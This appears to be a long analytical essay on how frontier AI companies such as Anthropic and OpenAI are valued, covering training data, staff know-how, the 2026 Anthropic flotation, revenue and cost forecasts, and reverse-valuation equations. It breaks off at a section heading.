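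GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for about four months in 2025. Epoch AI compared the gross profit from that period with OpenAI's research and development spending in the four months before the launch. Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin* puts the profit at about $3 billion and the spending at about $5 billion. At that rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed nearly seven months to cover the spending. The comparison is rough, because some of the $5 billion went on research for later models, and some of the research behind GPT-5 was done earlier. Epoch AI also notes that an unprofitable model need not be a bad investment.

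So the present weights are a small and short-lived part of what shareholders own. Frontier AI companies are worth their prices only if they can keep producing better weights than their competitors, for less than customers will pay to use them.

### Data: licensed, collected and commissioned

Demand for training data is growing fast. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that training data per active parameter (a weight the model uses for a given token) had roughly tripled each year in open-weight models since 2022. Besides using the public web, developers license data from publishers, collect it from their users, or pay people to produce it.

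Licensed data are scarce only because the law or a login page restricts access. The publisher can sell the same archive to several developers, so a licence seldom gives one of them a lasting lead. Old books and articles keep their value for years, while news and forum posts are worth most when fresh, which is one reason for a developer to pay for continuing access rather than a single copy. Most known prices come from press reports.

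| Seller and buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million in cash and credits, over five years |
| Reddit to Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| *New York Times* to Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| HarperCollins to an AI company, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years, half of it for the author |

These are small sums for a frontier AI company. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A developer that can replace one newspaper with another has little reason to pay much for either, even if it could not train a model without any. The low prices therefore do not show that text is unimportant to the models. Some of the deals also cover the right to display articles in answers, so only part of their price is for training.

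User data are harder for a rival to obtain. When a programmer accepts, corrects or rejects a model's code, the AI company learns where its model fails on real work, and only a company with many users can collect such records in bulk. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on the chats and coding sessions of users who did not opt out. The change did not cover business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue. Companies don't sell these records, so they have no market price. The records probably lose value quickly, because a company can learn little from a 2024 model's mistakes about how to improve one that works unaided for hours.

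Commissioned data include worked solutions by doctors, lawyers and programmers, and simulated workplaces where models can practise. Expert time is the scarce input, and specialised suppliers have grown large by organising it. Surge AI reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, and investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025. Problems lose much of their training value once models can solve them reliably, so developers have to keep buying harder ones.

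Commissioned data can also leak through the supplier, which learns what each customer is working on. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The deal ended Scale's neutrality, which had been part of what it sold, and its customers Google and OpenAI moved to end their work with it.

### Why a settlement is not a market price

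In September 2025 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers. It covered about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each. The total equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The settlement's $3,000 per book was for downloading millions of pirated copies and keeping them in a library. It was not the price of a book for AI training, though the $5,000 HarperCollins obtained can make it look like one. Judge William Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission. Anthropic could have bought and scanned a used copy of most of these books for a few dollars.

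The threat of damages determined the size of the payment. US law allows between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, whatever the owner has lost. For 482,000 books, that is from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic paid to remove a small chance of ruin shortly before it hoped to raise much more money. In return, it was released from past claims over those books, but it got no licence to use them in future and had to destroy the pirated files.

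The settlement is good evidence of what acquiring data carelessly can cost. An analyst should treat it as a legal expense that could recur at any developer with a similar history, and should not value a training set by multiplying its number of books by $3,000.

### Who owns what the staff know

In *Organization Capital and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2013), Andrea Eisfeldt and Dimitris Papanikolaou argue that key staff carry much of a company's organisation capital (its skills and ways of working) with them, so shareholders own only part of what that capital earns.

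Shareholders keep less of the earnings from staff know-how when the staff could earn more elsewhere. Suppose a team's know-how brings in 100 at its present company and would bring in 60 at a new one, after the cost of moving. The team can demand at least 60, so shareholders keep at most 40. If investors become keener to fund new laboratories and the 60 rises to 80, the most shareholders can keep falls from 40 to 20, even though the company's products and customers haven't changed.

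In the model, a wave of new technology raises what talented staff could get by leaving, at many companies at once. Shareholders cannot avoid the resulting loss by spreading their money across companies that all depend on talent, so they demand a higher return, which lowers the share price for the same expected profit.

To test this, Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou estimated each US listed company's organisation capital from its past selling, general and administrative costs, assuming that 15% of that capital wears out each year. Within each industry, they sorted companies into five groups by the ratio of organisation capital to total assets. From 1970 to 2008, shares in the top group returned 4.6 percentage points a year more than shares in the bottom group. Companies with more organisation capital were also more likely to name the loss of key staff as a risk in their annual reports, which supports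 the explanation. But the cost measure is crude because it includes ordinary office expenses, and other differences between the groups could account for some of the difference in returns.

A gap of 4.6 points is nearly as large as the increase in the discount rate, from 10% to 15%, that cut the value of a hypothetical company's later cash from 492 to 194. Simply adding 4.6 points to an AI company's discount rate would be a mistake, because the figure compares the two ends of a broad market. But it suggests that dependence on talent can cost shareholders a good deal even if nobody leaves.

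By this reasoning, AI researchers are in a strong position. California does not enforce agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law protects documents and code, but a researcher who remembers which approaches failed can save a new employer months of experiments. This knowledge goes out of date as methods change, so researchers have a reason to sell it while it is still useful.

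### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

The board had legal control of the weights, the code and the brand throughout. It gave way because these assets would have been worth much less without the staff. Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible, since it already had rights to use OpenAI's technology and owned the computers to run it. The outside figure in the example above was probably close to 100.

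However, the employees, who were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, wanted the same thing as the investors, so staff were not taking value from investors. The losers were the directors of a non-profit organisation, who had no shares to protect.

In November 2023 OpenAI faced losing nearly all its staff at once. Over the next few years many of its leading researchers left, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its technology chief, Mira Murati. In November 2026 investors reportedly still valued the company at $1.25 trillion, more than 14 times the 2023 figure. OpenAI could evidently replace even very prominent people when they left one at a time.

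### Buying people without buying the company

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up by hiring. Altman said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but a Meta executive called the claim exaggerated. The *New York Times* reported a package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. The *Wall Street Journal* reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Murati's new company, that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch declined at first but joined in October.

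Meta's first Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 156.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 156.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Epoch AI. Meta had come close to the leaders within a year, but it had also spent heavily on compute, and nobody outside the company can separate the effect of that spending from the effect of the researchers' work. By July it was selling an updated version near or below cost, Rolfes estimates. The researchers have been paid well and customers have a cheap model, but Meta's shareholders will have to earn their return elsewhere, for example in advertising.

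Other companies have hired a start-up's leading staff and paid to license its technology without buying the start-up itself. The payment amounts are reported figures.

| Start-up and buyer | Payment | Last valuation before the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | $4 billion |
| Character.AI, Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | $1 billion |
| Windsurf, Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | $1.25 billion |
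| Groq, Nvidia, December 2025 | About $20 billion | $6.9 billion |

Such deals are quicker than a takeover and may attract less attention from competition authorities. The fee is nearly a price for the team apart from its company, but it also covers technology. At Groq, that technology was a chip design, which may have been worth more than the people.

Who gets the money depends on how the parties split it between the licence fee and pay. Inflection's investors reportedly received a little more than they had put in, although the company had been valued at $4 billion a year earlier. At Windsurf, many of the employees Google did not hire stood to get little until another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company a few days later.

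Character.AI kept its weights but said after its deal with Google that it would rely more on other companies' models. Without the team to improve them, its own models were not worth the cost of maintaining. Google rehired Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer and gave him a leading technical role on Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the frontier models that Rolfes compared in July 2026, and it was less than half the price of Opus. Thousands of people worked on it, so only some of the credit belongs to the deal.

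### Laboratories valued before they had revenue

Investors have also backed teams before they had a product. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in April 2025, less than a year after its founding. Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion that summer at a valuation of $12 billion, a few months before it released its first product.

Investors who pay such a price for a company with no customers and few weights must be paying mostly for the founders, the staff they can attract and the chance that they discover something. But the $12 billion was not a price for talent alone, because it included the $2 billion of new cash. Investors in such rounds also usually get their money back before the founders if the company fails or is sold for little, so shares with that protection are worth more than the founders' shares.

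The people can still leave. Daniel Gross, who co-founded and ran Safe Superintelligence, went to Meta within months of the $32 billion round. Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta too, and two more of the startup's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Thinking Machines nevertheless released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, in July 2026 and let anyone download the weights, as Tunguz notes. Investors who valued the company at $12 billion must hope to profit from something other than exclusive control of those weights, such as services built around them or better models later.

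### When AI does the research

Anthropic's plan depends on AI that improves its own successors, and researchers at OpenAI already rely heavily on AI tools. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that these researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling about every month. Research output may not grow at the same pace.

As long as people choose the problems and judge the results, better tools probably raise the value of the best researchers. One person can direct experiments that used to need a team, so a good choice of direction affects much more work. The outside figure, in Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou's terms, also rises, because a handful of people with AI agents can now start a laboratory that once needed hundreds of staff. They would still need compute, and as long as it is scarce, an employer with large compute contracts has leverage over them that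 an employment contract doesn't provide.

If AI could choose and judge research as well as people do, the know-how would sit mainly in weights, code and experiment records, which the company owns and keeps when staff leave. More of the profit would go to shareholders and less to pay. This would favour companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI over the start-ups that depend on hiring their staff.

Knowledge stored in weights is easier to copy than knowledge spread across several thousand employees. If a model did a company's AI research, a thief who copied its weights could take the abilities of the whole research department. A company that sold access to the model would also give its rivals the means to catch up, while one that kept it private would give up the revenue. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so keeping it private might not preserve the advantage for long. The lasting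 profit could then go to whoever owns the chips and power stations that all such models need.

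## How do analysts forecast a frontier AI company's earnings?

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mawson (2026), in *Anthropic's $2tn IPO bet divides analysts*. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29 billion, about 14 times the figure for the first half of 2025. Analysts cannot extrapolate such growth for ten years, so most forecast customers, usage, prices and each large cost separately, then combine them. Anthropic's prospectus supplies most of the starting figures. OpenAI has only filed confidentially to go public, so outsiders forecast its earnings from leaks and press reports.

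### Customers, usage and price

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use. Revenue from these businesses is the number of customers, times the number of tasks each one runs, times the price of a task.

Damodaran notes that more than 1,900 Anthropic customers spent at least $1 million in the past year, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. But most of the growth came from existing customers using more. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers who were paying a year ago now pay nine times as much. The median for listed software companies is 110%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Anthropic's excludes individual subscribers and smaller accounts.

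A forecast therefore depends heavily on how much more existing customers will use AI. Business users who don't use Claude Code, the programming tool, each cost their employers less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of users each cost about $1,500 a month. If accountants and lawyers come to use AI the way programmers do, revenue could multiply without any new customers. In *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion*, Khan (2026) sees room for this growth because Claude accounts for less than 0.1% of total spending at the large US companies that already buy it.

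Some forecasts start from the size of the market instead. Anthropic's prospectus cites a market of more than $40 trillion, a figure Cape Fear Advisors traced to the wages of all the world's knowledge workers. Those wages are an upper limit at best, since no employer would pay as much for the software as for the staff it replaces. In slides published by NYU Stern, Damodaran warns that founders and bankers have turned market-size figures into a gaming tool.

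Anthropic's revenue also depends partly on a few large customers. Damodaran puts the top five customers' share of revenue at 25%. Mawson's figures imply that this share fell from about 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third, when the five paid an average of about $710 million each. Losing a customer of that size would cost Anthropic roughly 4% of its revenue.

Falling prices reduce revenue unless customers use the models more. Anthropic says each new release cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. If customers pay 35% less per task, they must run 54% more tasks to keep revenue level. So far they have run many more. Anthropic cut its price with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and quarterly revenue growth then rose from 48% to 132%, according to Armstrong. Opus 4.5 was also a better model, so an analyst cannot tell how much of the extra usage came from the lower price.

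Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). Damodaran attributes the slowdown to OpenAI winning market share, Anthropic running short of compute, and some businesses moving to cheaper open models. Armstrong adds that Anthropic cut off customers who broke its usage rules, mostly AI developers training on Claude's answers, who had supplied 5% to 7% of revenue. The forecast depends a good deal on how much weight an analyst gives each cause, because a compute shortage ends when new machines arrive, whereas customers lost to OpenAI may never return.

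Cape Fear Advisors measured eight growth rates from the prospectus, and even the slowest would bring revenue to $193 billion over the next year. If growth keeps slowing as it did in the third quarter, with each quarter's rate roughly a third of the one before, revenue would reach only about $82 billion.

### Gross and net revenue

Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic can record revenue of $100 and an expense of $20 (gross booking) or revenue of $80 (net booking). If its other costs are $50, it earns $30 in both cases, but its profit margin is 30% with gross booking and 37.5% with net booking.

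Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic books these sales gross. This doesn't affect cash flow, but it can mislead anyone who compares companies by revenue. If investors pay 12.5 times revenue for a company that books net, applying that multiple to this business's gross revenue of 100 values it at 1,250, instead of the 1,000 implied by its net revenue of 80. Rolfes (2026) guessed in *Anthropic*, a June note for PitchBook, that sales involving Amazon and Google made up 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue, so the adjustment could be large.

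### Serving, training and pay

Anthropic's compute costs fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Damodaran. Measured over half-years, they fell from 201% to 55%. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, the first in its filed accounts.

In the third quarter the ratio rose again, to nearly 60%, because Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on compute. Rolfes had written in June that a rise in this quarter would show that the second-quarter improvement was a matter of timing, because Anthropic's introductory discount on a large data centre it rents from SpaceX was due to end in July. The rise supports his warning, but half of the third-quarter bill was for short-term compute at unusually high prices, which Anthropic can avoid once its longer contracts begin to supply capacity.

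A forecast of compute costs depends on how much of the compute serves customers and how much trains new models. Take a company with revenue of 100 and compute costs of 55. When its revenue doubles, compute costs rise to 110 if all of the compute serves customers, but only to 70 if 40 of the 55 is a fixed training budget.

Outsiders' estimates of this split differ widely. *Fortune*'s Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the first half, which implies a gross margin of 85%. Rolfes estimated a margin of about 44% for the second quarter, but he deducted all compute, including what was used for research, so his figure is probably too low. Kahn's split also deserves little weight, because he puts research compute at $9.7 billion, which is more than the $8.95 billion that Anthropic reported for all compute and infrastructure.

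Staff pay is easier to forecast in cash than in shares. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the first half was $2.3 billion higher than its reported result. If share awards account for most of that difference, they cost up to 14% of revenue. Its headcount grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300, far more slowly than its revenue, so pay has been shrinking as a percentage of revenue. That percentage could rise again if rivals bid harder for researchers.

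### Seven totals for one set of commitments

Press reports of what Anthropic has agreed to pay for compute and other infrastructure range from $276 billion to $901 billion. The figures differ partly because the reports used different versions of the prospectus. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report, drew on a confidential draft, while Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) used later amendments. Most of the remaining difference comes from which commitments each report counts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts only the minimum that Anthropic must pay three companies whether or not it uses their machines.

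| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| $475 billion | Cloud computing from all main partners | Kahn |
| $518 billion | Spending with six partners over a decade, in the confidential draft | KSL |
| $630 billion | Seven infrastructure contracts in the October prospectus | Tully |
| $750 billion | Cloud computing plus leased chips | Kahn |
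| $895 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, early November | Radar Digital |
| $901 billion | The same, on 10 November | EconoTimes |

Of the $895 billion, about $682 billion is firm, and the other $214 billion depends on conditions or can be terminated. The right to terminate makes a large difference in the SpaceX contract. As Rolfes described it in June, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. From October 2026, Anthropic would owe $40 billion if the contract runs its course, but less than $4 billion if it gives notice at once.

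For an earnings forecast, the timing of payments matters more than the total. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's contracts for future sales were much smaller, at about $10.8 billion at the end of June, according to Kahn.

### A forecast for one year

These figures are enough for a rough forecast of the year to September 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter costs, excluding compute and the charge for matching donations, were about a third of revenue, and the table holds that share constant. In the slow case, compute costs the $71 billion already due. In the fast cases, compute stays at its second-quarter or third-quarter share of revenue.

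| $ billion | Growth keeps slowing | Fast growth, compute at 48% | Fast growth, compute at 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 82 | 193 | 193 |
| Compute | 71 | 93 | 112 |
| Other costs | 27 | 64 | 64 |
| Operating result | −16 | 36 | 17 |

In the slow case, Anthropic's revenue of $82 billion would be more than double that of the previous twelve months, but the company would lose money because it had bought compute for faster growth. This is not a forecast of bankruptcy, since Anthropic had about $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after its flotation and might sublet spare machines or cut its research.

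### Multiples, and when they mislead

At $1.6 trillion, Anthropic is worth about 24 times its third-quarter run rate. An analyst who applied a fixed multiple of 24 all year would have raised the valuation by almost half between the second and third quarters, even though the main news was that growth had slowed. The multiple should have fallen along with expected growth.

The company's definition of run rate matters too. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage revenue by 13 and a month of subscription revenue by 12, so one busy month, perhaps after a popular release, can raise the annualized figure.

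Analysts can avoid part of this problem by applying a multiple to forecast revenue. Anthropic has reportedly projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, and investors are willing to apply multiples to revenue that far ahead, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. In late October, investors valued Alphabet at 8.4 times its revenue and Meta at 6.7 times. At those multiples, revenue of $195 billion would make Anthropic worth $1.3 trillion to $1.6 trillion at the end of 2028, or about $1.0 trillion to $1.3 trillion today at a discount rate of 12%.

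This calculation will be wrong if Anthropic is less profitable than Alphabet and Meta, or if it misses the projection, which requires revenue to roughly double in both 2027 and 2028. ION Analytics describes a scenario where the market is too small for $200 billion and training costs keep cash margins from rising, though it does not consider this the most likely outcome.

### Discounted cash flow with scenarios

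A single forecast of cash flows says little about a company like Anthropic, so most analysts draw up several and either show them side by side or average them:

value = sum of (probability of each scenario × value in that scenario)

Morningstar's Khan values Anthropic at $3 trillion in his bull case, $1.7 trillion in his base case and $500 billion in his bear case. The weighted average is $1.73 trillion if those cases have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and $1.23 trillion if they have probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. Both sets of probabilities are defensible, so the same three cases can support valuations about $500 billion apart.

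Scenarios can also combine assumptions that need not go together. In Rolfes's scenarios, revenue and margins are both high in the bull case and both low in the bear case. None of his cases covers very high usage with thin margins, which a price war could produce.

Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, rejects cash-flow models for such a young business. He accepts them for a mature electricity company, whose cash flows are reasonably predictable, but argues that nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years and that the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics. He is right about the inputs. But a valuation multiple relies on the same guesses without showing them, and anyone who buys the shares at $1.6 trillion is making them too. A cash-flow model is mainly useful for showing which guess a valuation depends on.

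### Valuing the right to continue

A company develops a frontier model in stages, and after a bad result it can stop before spending the rest of the money. Option methods include the value of this choice, which an ordinary forecast misses if it assumes the company will continue regardless.

Suppose a research programme costs 10 today. In a year, a test shows whether the model has reached its milestone, and finishing the product then costs another 60. The chance of success is 30%. A successful product is worth 160 at that point and a failed one 20. With a discount rate of 15%, the calculation is:

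value today = (0.3 × result after success + 0.7 × result after failure) ÷ 1.15 − 10

| | Result after success | Result after failure | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish whatever happens | 160 − 60 = 100 | 20 − 60 = −40 | −8 |
| Stop after failure | 100 | 0 | +16 |
| Stop after failure, but still owe 42 of the 60 | 100 | −42 | −9 |

The right to stop is worth about 24, enough to turn a bad project into a good one. The last row differs only in that the company has already promised to pay 70% of the second stage. Stopping then costs 42 and finishing costs 40, so the company has no reason to stop and the option is worth nothing. The 70% is also the non-cancellable share of Anthropic's seven large infrastructure contracts. Compute can be moved to another project, unlike the money in this example, but a company with such contracts is less free to stop than one would expect from its research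 plans.

More uncertainty raises the value of an option. If success were worth 174 and failure 14, the product's average value would not change, but the programme with a free right to stop would be worth 20 instead of 16. An analyst who accounts for uncertainty by raising the discount rate would have given the programme a lower value.

Option valuation works best for drugs, where a clinical trial has a clear pass mark and past trials give a rough success rate. An AI laboratory has no such record, so the example's 30% chance of success is a guess. Textbook option formulas avoid the need for this guess by using the price of a traded asset that moves with the project, but no traded asset tracks a research milestone. The example also assumes that only one company succeeds. If two rivals pass the same test within weeks, the product may be worth 80 instead of 160, and the option is then worth less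 than the 10 it costs. An analyst whose cash-flow forecast already includes the successful product would count it twice by adding the option's value.

### Why the valuations differ

Damodaran published a final valuation of $1.48 trillion shortly before the flotation, according to *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. He assumed that revenue would be nearly $1 trillion in 2036, with a range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, and that each $3 of extra revenue would require $1 of new capital.

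The research firm New Constructs is at the other end, and its lowest scenario values the shares at $144 billion. That scenario assumes that revenue grows by 1,000% in 2026, doubles in 2027 and then grows by 20% a year until 2035 (Dina, 2026, *Research firm calls Anthropic the 'most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*).

| Valuation | Value of the shares | Revenue | Other published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
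| Khan, bull | $3 trillion | Grows over 60% a year for five years | 26 times 2027 sales |
| Khan, base | $1.7 trillion | Grows 47% a year for five years | 13 times 2027 sales |
| Khan, bear | $500 billion | Grows 22% a year for five years | 6 times sales |
| Damodaran | $1.48 trillion | Near $1 trillion in 2036 | Operating margin 27.5%, discount rate 9.74% |
| Rolfes, bull | $1.15–1.65 trillion | $400–500 billion in 2030 | Cash margin 40–45%, discount rate 12% |
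| Rolfes, base | $550–875 billion | $250–350 billion in 2030 | Cash margin 30–35%, discount rate 12% |
| Rolfes, bear | $180–290 billion | $150–200 billion in 2030 | Cash margin 15–20%, discount rate 12% |
| New Constructs, middle | $1.1 trillion | Grows 36% a year from 2028 | |
| New Constructs, low | $144 billion | Grows 20% a year from 2028 | After-tax margin rising to 20% |

The broker Needham set a target of $150 a share. The flotation price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so the target implies a value of roughly $2.7 trillion, not far below Khan's bull case. Share targets are usually set for about a year ahead, which makes the comparison a little less extreme. The average target among the first five analysts to recommend the shares was about $116, or about $2.1 trillion for the company.

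Differences in profit margin explain little of the spread in valuations. Damodaran assumes a margin of 27.5% before tax, or about 20% after tax, the same margin New Constructs eventually allows in its lowest scenario. Rolfes's base case assumes a higher margin than either, yet its valuation is about half of Damodaran's.

A good part of that gap comes from the discount rate. Rolfes's base case would be worth roughly $0.8 trillion to $1.3 trillion at Damodaran's 9.74%. Most of the rest comes from different assumptions about growth after 2030. Rolfes assumes cash flow will grow only 3% a year from then on, which would bring revenue to $300 billion to $420 billion in 2036, less than half of what Damodaran expects.

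Growth late in the period matters even more in the New Constructs model. Raising it from 20% to 36% a year multiplies 2035 revenue by 2.7, from about $430 billion to $1.2 trillion, and the company's value by more than seven. In the scenario that values the company at $144 billion, it earns $89 billion after tax in 2035. At a 10% discount rate and with no further growth, those profits would be worth about $380 billion today, so the model must also use a higher rate or deduct large amounts for investment and other claims.

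Morningstar's published multiples for Anthropic are inconsistent. At 26 times sales, its $3 trillion valuation for a scenario in which AI adoption goes better than expected implies 2027 revenue of $115 billion, while its base case implies $131 billion. Anthropic is unlikely to sell less in that scenario than in the base case in the year after its flotation, so the multiple of 26 may be an error or use another measure of value.

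Analysts' growth rates reflect a disagreement about competition. In *Chasing New Frontiers*, Khan (2026) expects Anthropic to earn more than its cost of capital for ten years, mainly because of its research know-how and other intangible assets. New Constructs argues that open models will keep closed ones from making a profit and that Anthropic has no viable business. Recent models have held their lead only briefly, which weakens the case for a confident ten-year forecast of high returns, but Anthropic's revenue from existing customers grew ninefold while cheaper open models were available.

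### Who has something to sell

The banks that underwrite an IPO earn a share of the money it raises, and they hope to win the company's next deal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Goldman Sachs first and Morgan Stanley second among its underwriters. According to Rolfes, the same two banks lead OpenAI's planned offering, so they gain from both deals if investors accept high prices for AI laboratories. Underwriters' analysts usually wait about 25 days before they publish, which would put their first ratings on Anthropic in mid-December. Needham did not underwrite the deal, but a broker still earns commissions when clients trade and may want banking work later.

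Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%. Both also sell it compute and resell Claude, so they benefit from optimism about the company. Anthropic made the 2028 revenue projection itself when it was about to sell shares.

Pessimistic analysts also have commercial interests. New Constructs sells stock research, and calling a famous company ridiculous helps advertise it. Morningstar sells ratings and data and owns PitchBook, so Khan's and Rolfes's valuations come from the same group, though their base cases are far apart. Damodaran has no evident stake in the price, and his valuation is the easiest to check because he publishes his assumptions.

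### Forecasts already overtaken

Early revenue forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly too low. Reuters reported in December 2022 that OpenAI expected revenue of $1 billion in 2024, and the *New York Times* reported in September 2024 that it expected $11.6 billion in 2025. In February 2025, The Information reported Anthropic's base case for that year, and in October 2025, Reuters reported Anthropic's run-rate goal for the end of 2026.

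| Forecast | Made | Forecast, $ billion | Result, $ billion | Result against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue, 2024 | 2022 | 1 | About 3.7 | +270% |
| OpenAI revenue, 2025 | September 2024 | 11.6 | About 13 | +12% |
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | February 2025 | 2.2 | 4.59 | +109% |
| Anthropic run rate, end of 2026 | October 2025 | 20–26 | 68, by the third quarter | +160% to +240% |
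| Anthropic revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Spring 2026 | At least 10.9 | 11.6 | +6% |
| Anthropic revenue, 2026 (Rolfes) | June 2026 | 35–44 | 50, if the fourth quarter only matches the third | +14% to +43% |
| OpenAI annualised revenue | August 2026 | Nearly 70 | Cut to 50 in September | About −28% |

In 2025, Anthropic's base case for all of 2027 was $12 billion in revenue, but the company took in more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Information reported in November 2025 that Anthropic hoped for up to $70 billion in 2028, which is less than 40% of the figure investors now use. Outside analysts' estimates were also too low. Rolfes estimated net revenue retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%, while Anthropic later reported about 900% on its own definition.

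OpenAI's decision to cut its forecast by nearly $20 billion within a month is the exception, and it matters because it is the most recent entry. The table also covers only the two laboratories that grew fastest. A list that included start-ups such as Inflection, which gave up competing at the frontier, would contain many forecasts that were too high. The record is therefore better evidence that revenue is hard to predict than that the next forecast will be too low.

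Profit forecasts depend on what the forecaster leaves out. Anthropic projected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026 and reported $974 million. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) predicted a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Anthropic reported a loss of $567 million, which would have been a profit of $1.4 billion without a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

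Cost forecasts have also been too low. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* cites internal projections of about $80 billion in cloud costs through 2029. By November 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, more than five times as much for a period only one year longer. The Information reported that OpenAI told investors in 2025 that it would burn $115 billion in cash through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously expected. An analyst who raises a revenue forecast because earlier ones were too low has the same reason to raise the forecast for compute costs.

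## How much would these companies have to earn to justify their prices?

Revenue forecasts for AI companies have missed by wide margins. A reverse valuation doesn't need a forecast, because it starts from the price and solves for the revenue that would justify it. Peterson did this for OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion and for Anthropic at its May valuation of $965 billion. On his central assumptions, each company would need more than $1.3 trillion of revenue in year ten, around 2036. On more favourable assumptions, each would need less than $400 billion.

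### The equation

For a ten-year forecast, Peterson's equation is:

*λ* × *P* = [sum of *R*ₜ × *m*ₜ ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* for years 1 to 10] + *q* × *R*₁₀ × *m*₁₀ × (1 + *g*) ÷ [(*r* − *g*) × (1 + *r*)^10]

The sum in brackets is the value of the first ten years' cash, and the rest is the terminal value. Revenue grows by the same percentage every year, and the cash margin rises in equal steps:

*R*ₜ = *R*₀ × (*R*₁₀ ÷ *R*₀)^(*t* ÷ 10)

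*m*ₜ = *m*₀ + (*m*₁₀ − *m*₀) × *t* ÷ 10

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the reference case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P* | Announced valuation | OpenAI $852 billion, Anthropic $965 billion | Observed |
| *R*₀ | Annualised revenue at the start | OpenAI $24 billion, Anthropic $47 billion | Observed |
| *R*₁₀ | Revenue in year ten | | Solved for |
| *λ* | Share of the price that the operations must justify | 1 | Assumed |
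| *m*ₜ | Cash margin in year *t*: free cash flow as a share of revenue | Rises from −10% to 25% | Assumed |
| *r* | Discount rate | 15% | Assumed |
| *g* | Yearly growth after year ten | 2% | Assumed |
| *q* | Share of the terminal value that counts | 1 | Assumed |

The ten-year period is an assumption too. The cash margin is the share of revenue left after a company pays to serve customers, train new models and add capacity, so Peterson does not forecast those costs separately. His amounts include inflation, so if prices rose by 2% a year, revenue of $1.469 trillion in year ten would be worth about $1.2 trillion in today's money.

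### Revenue of $1.4 trillion or $400 billion

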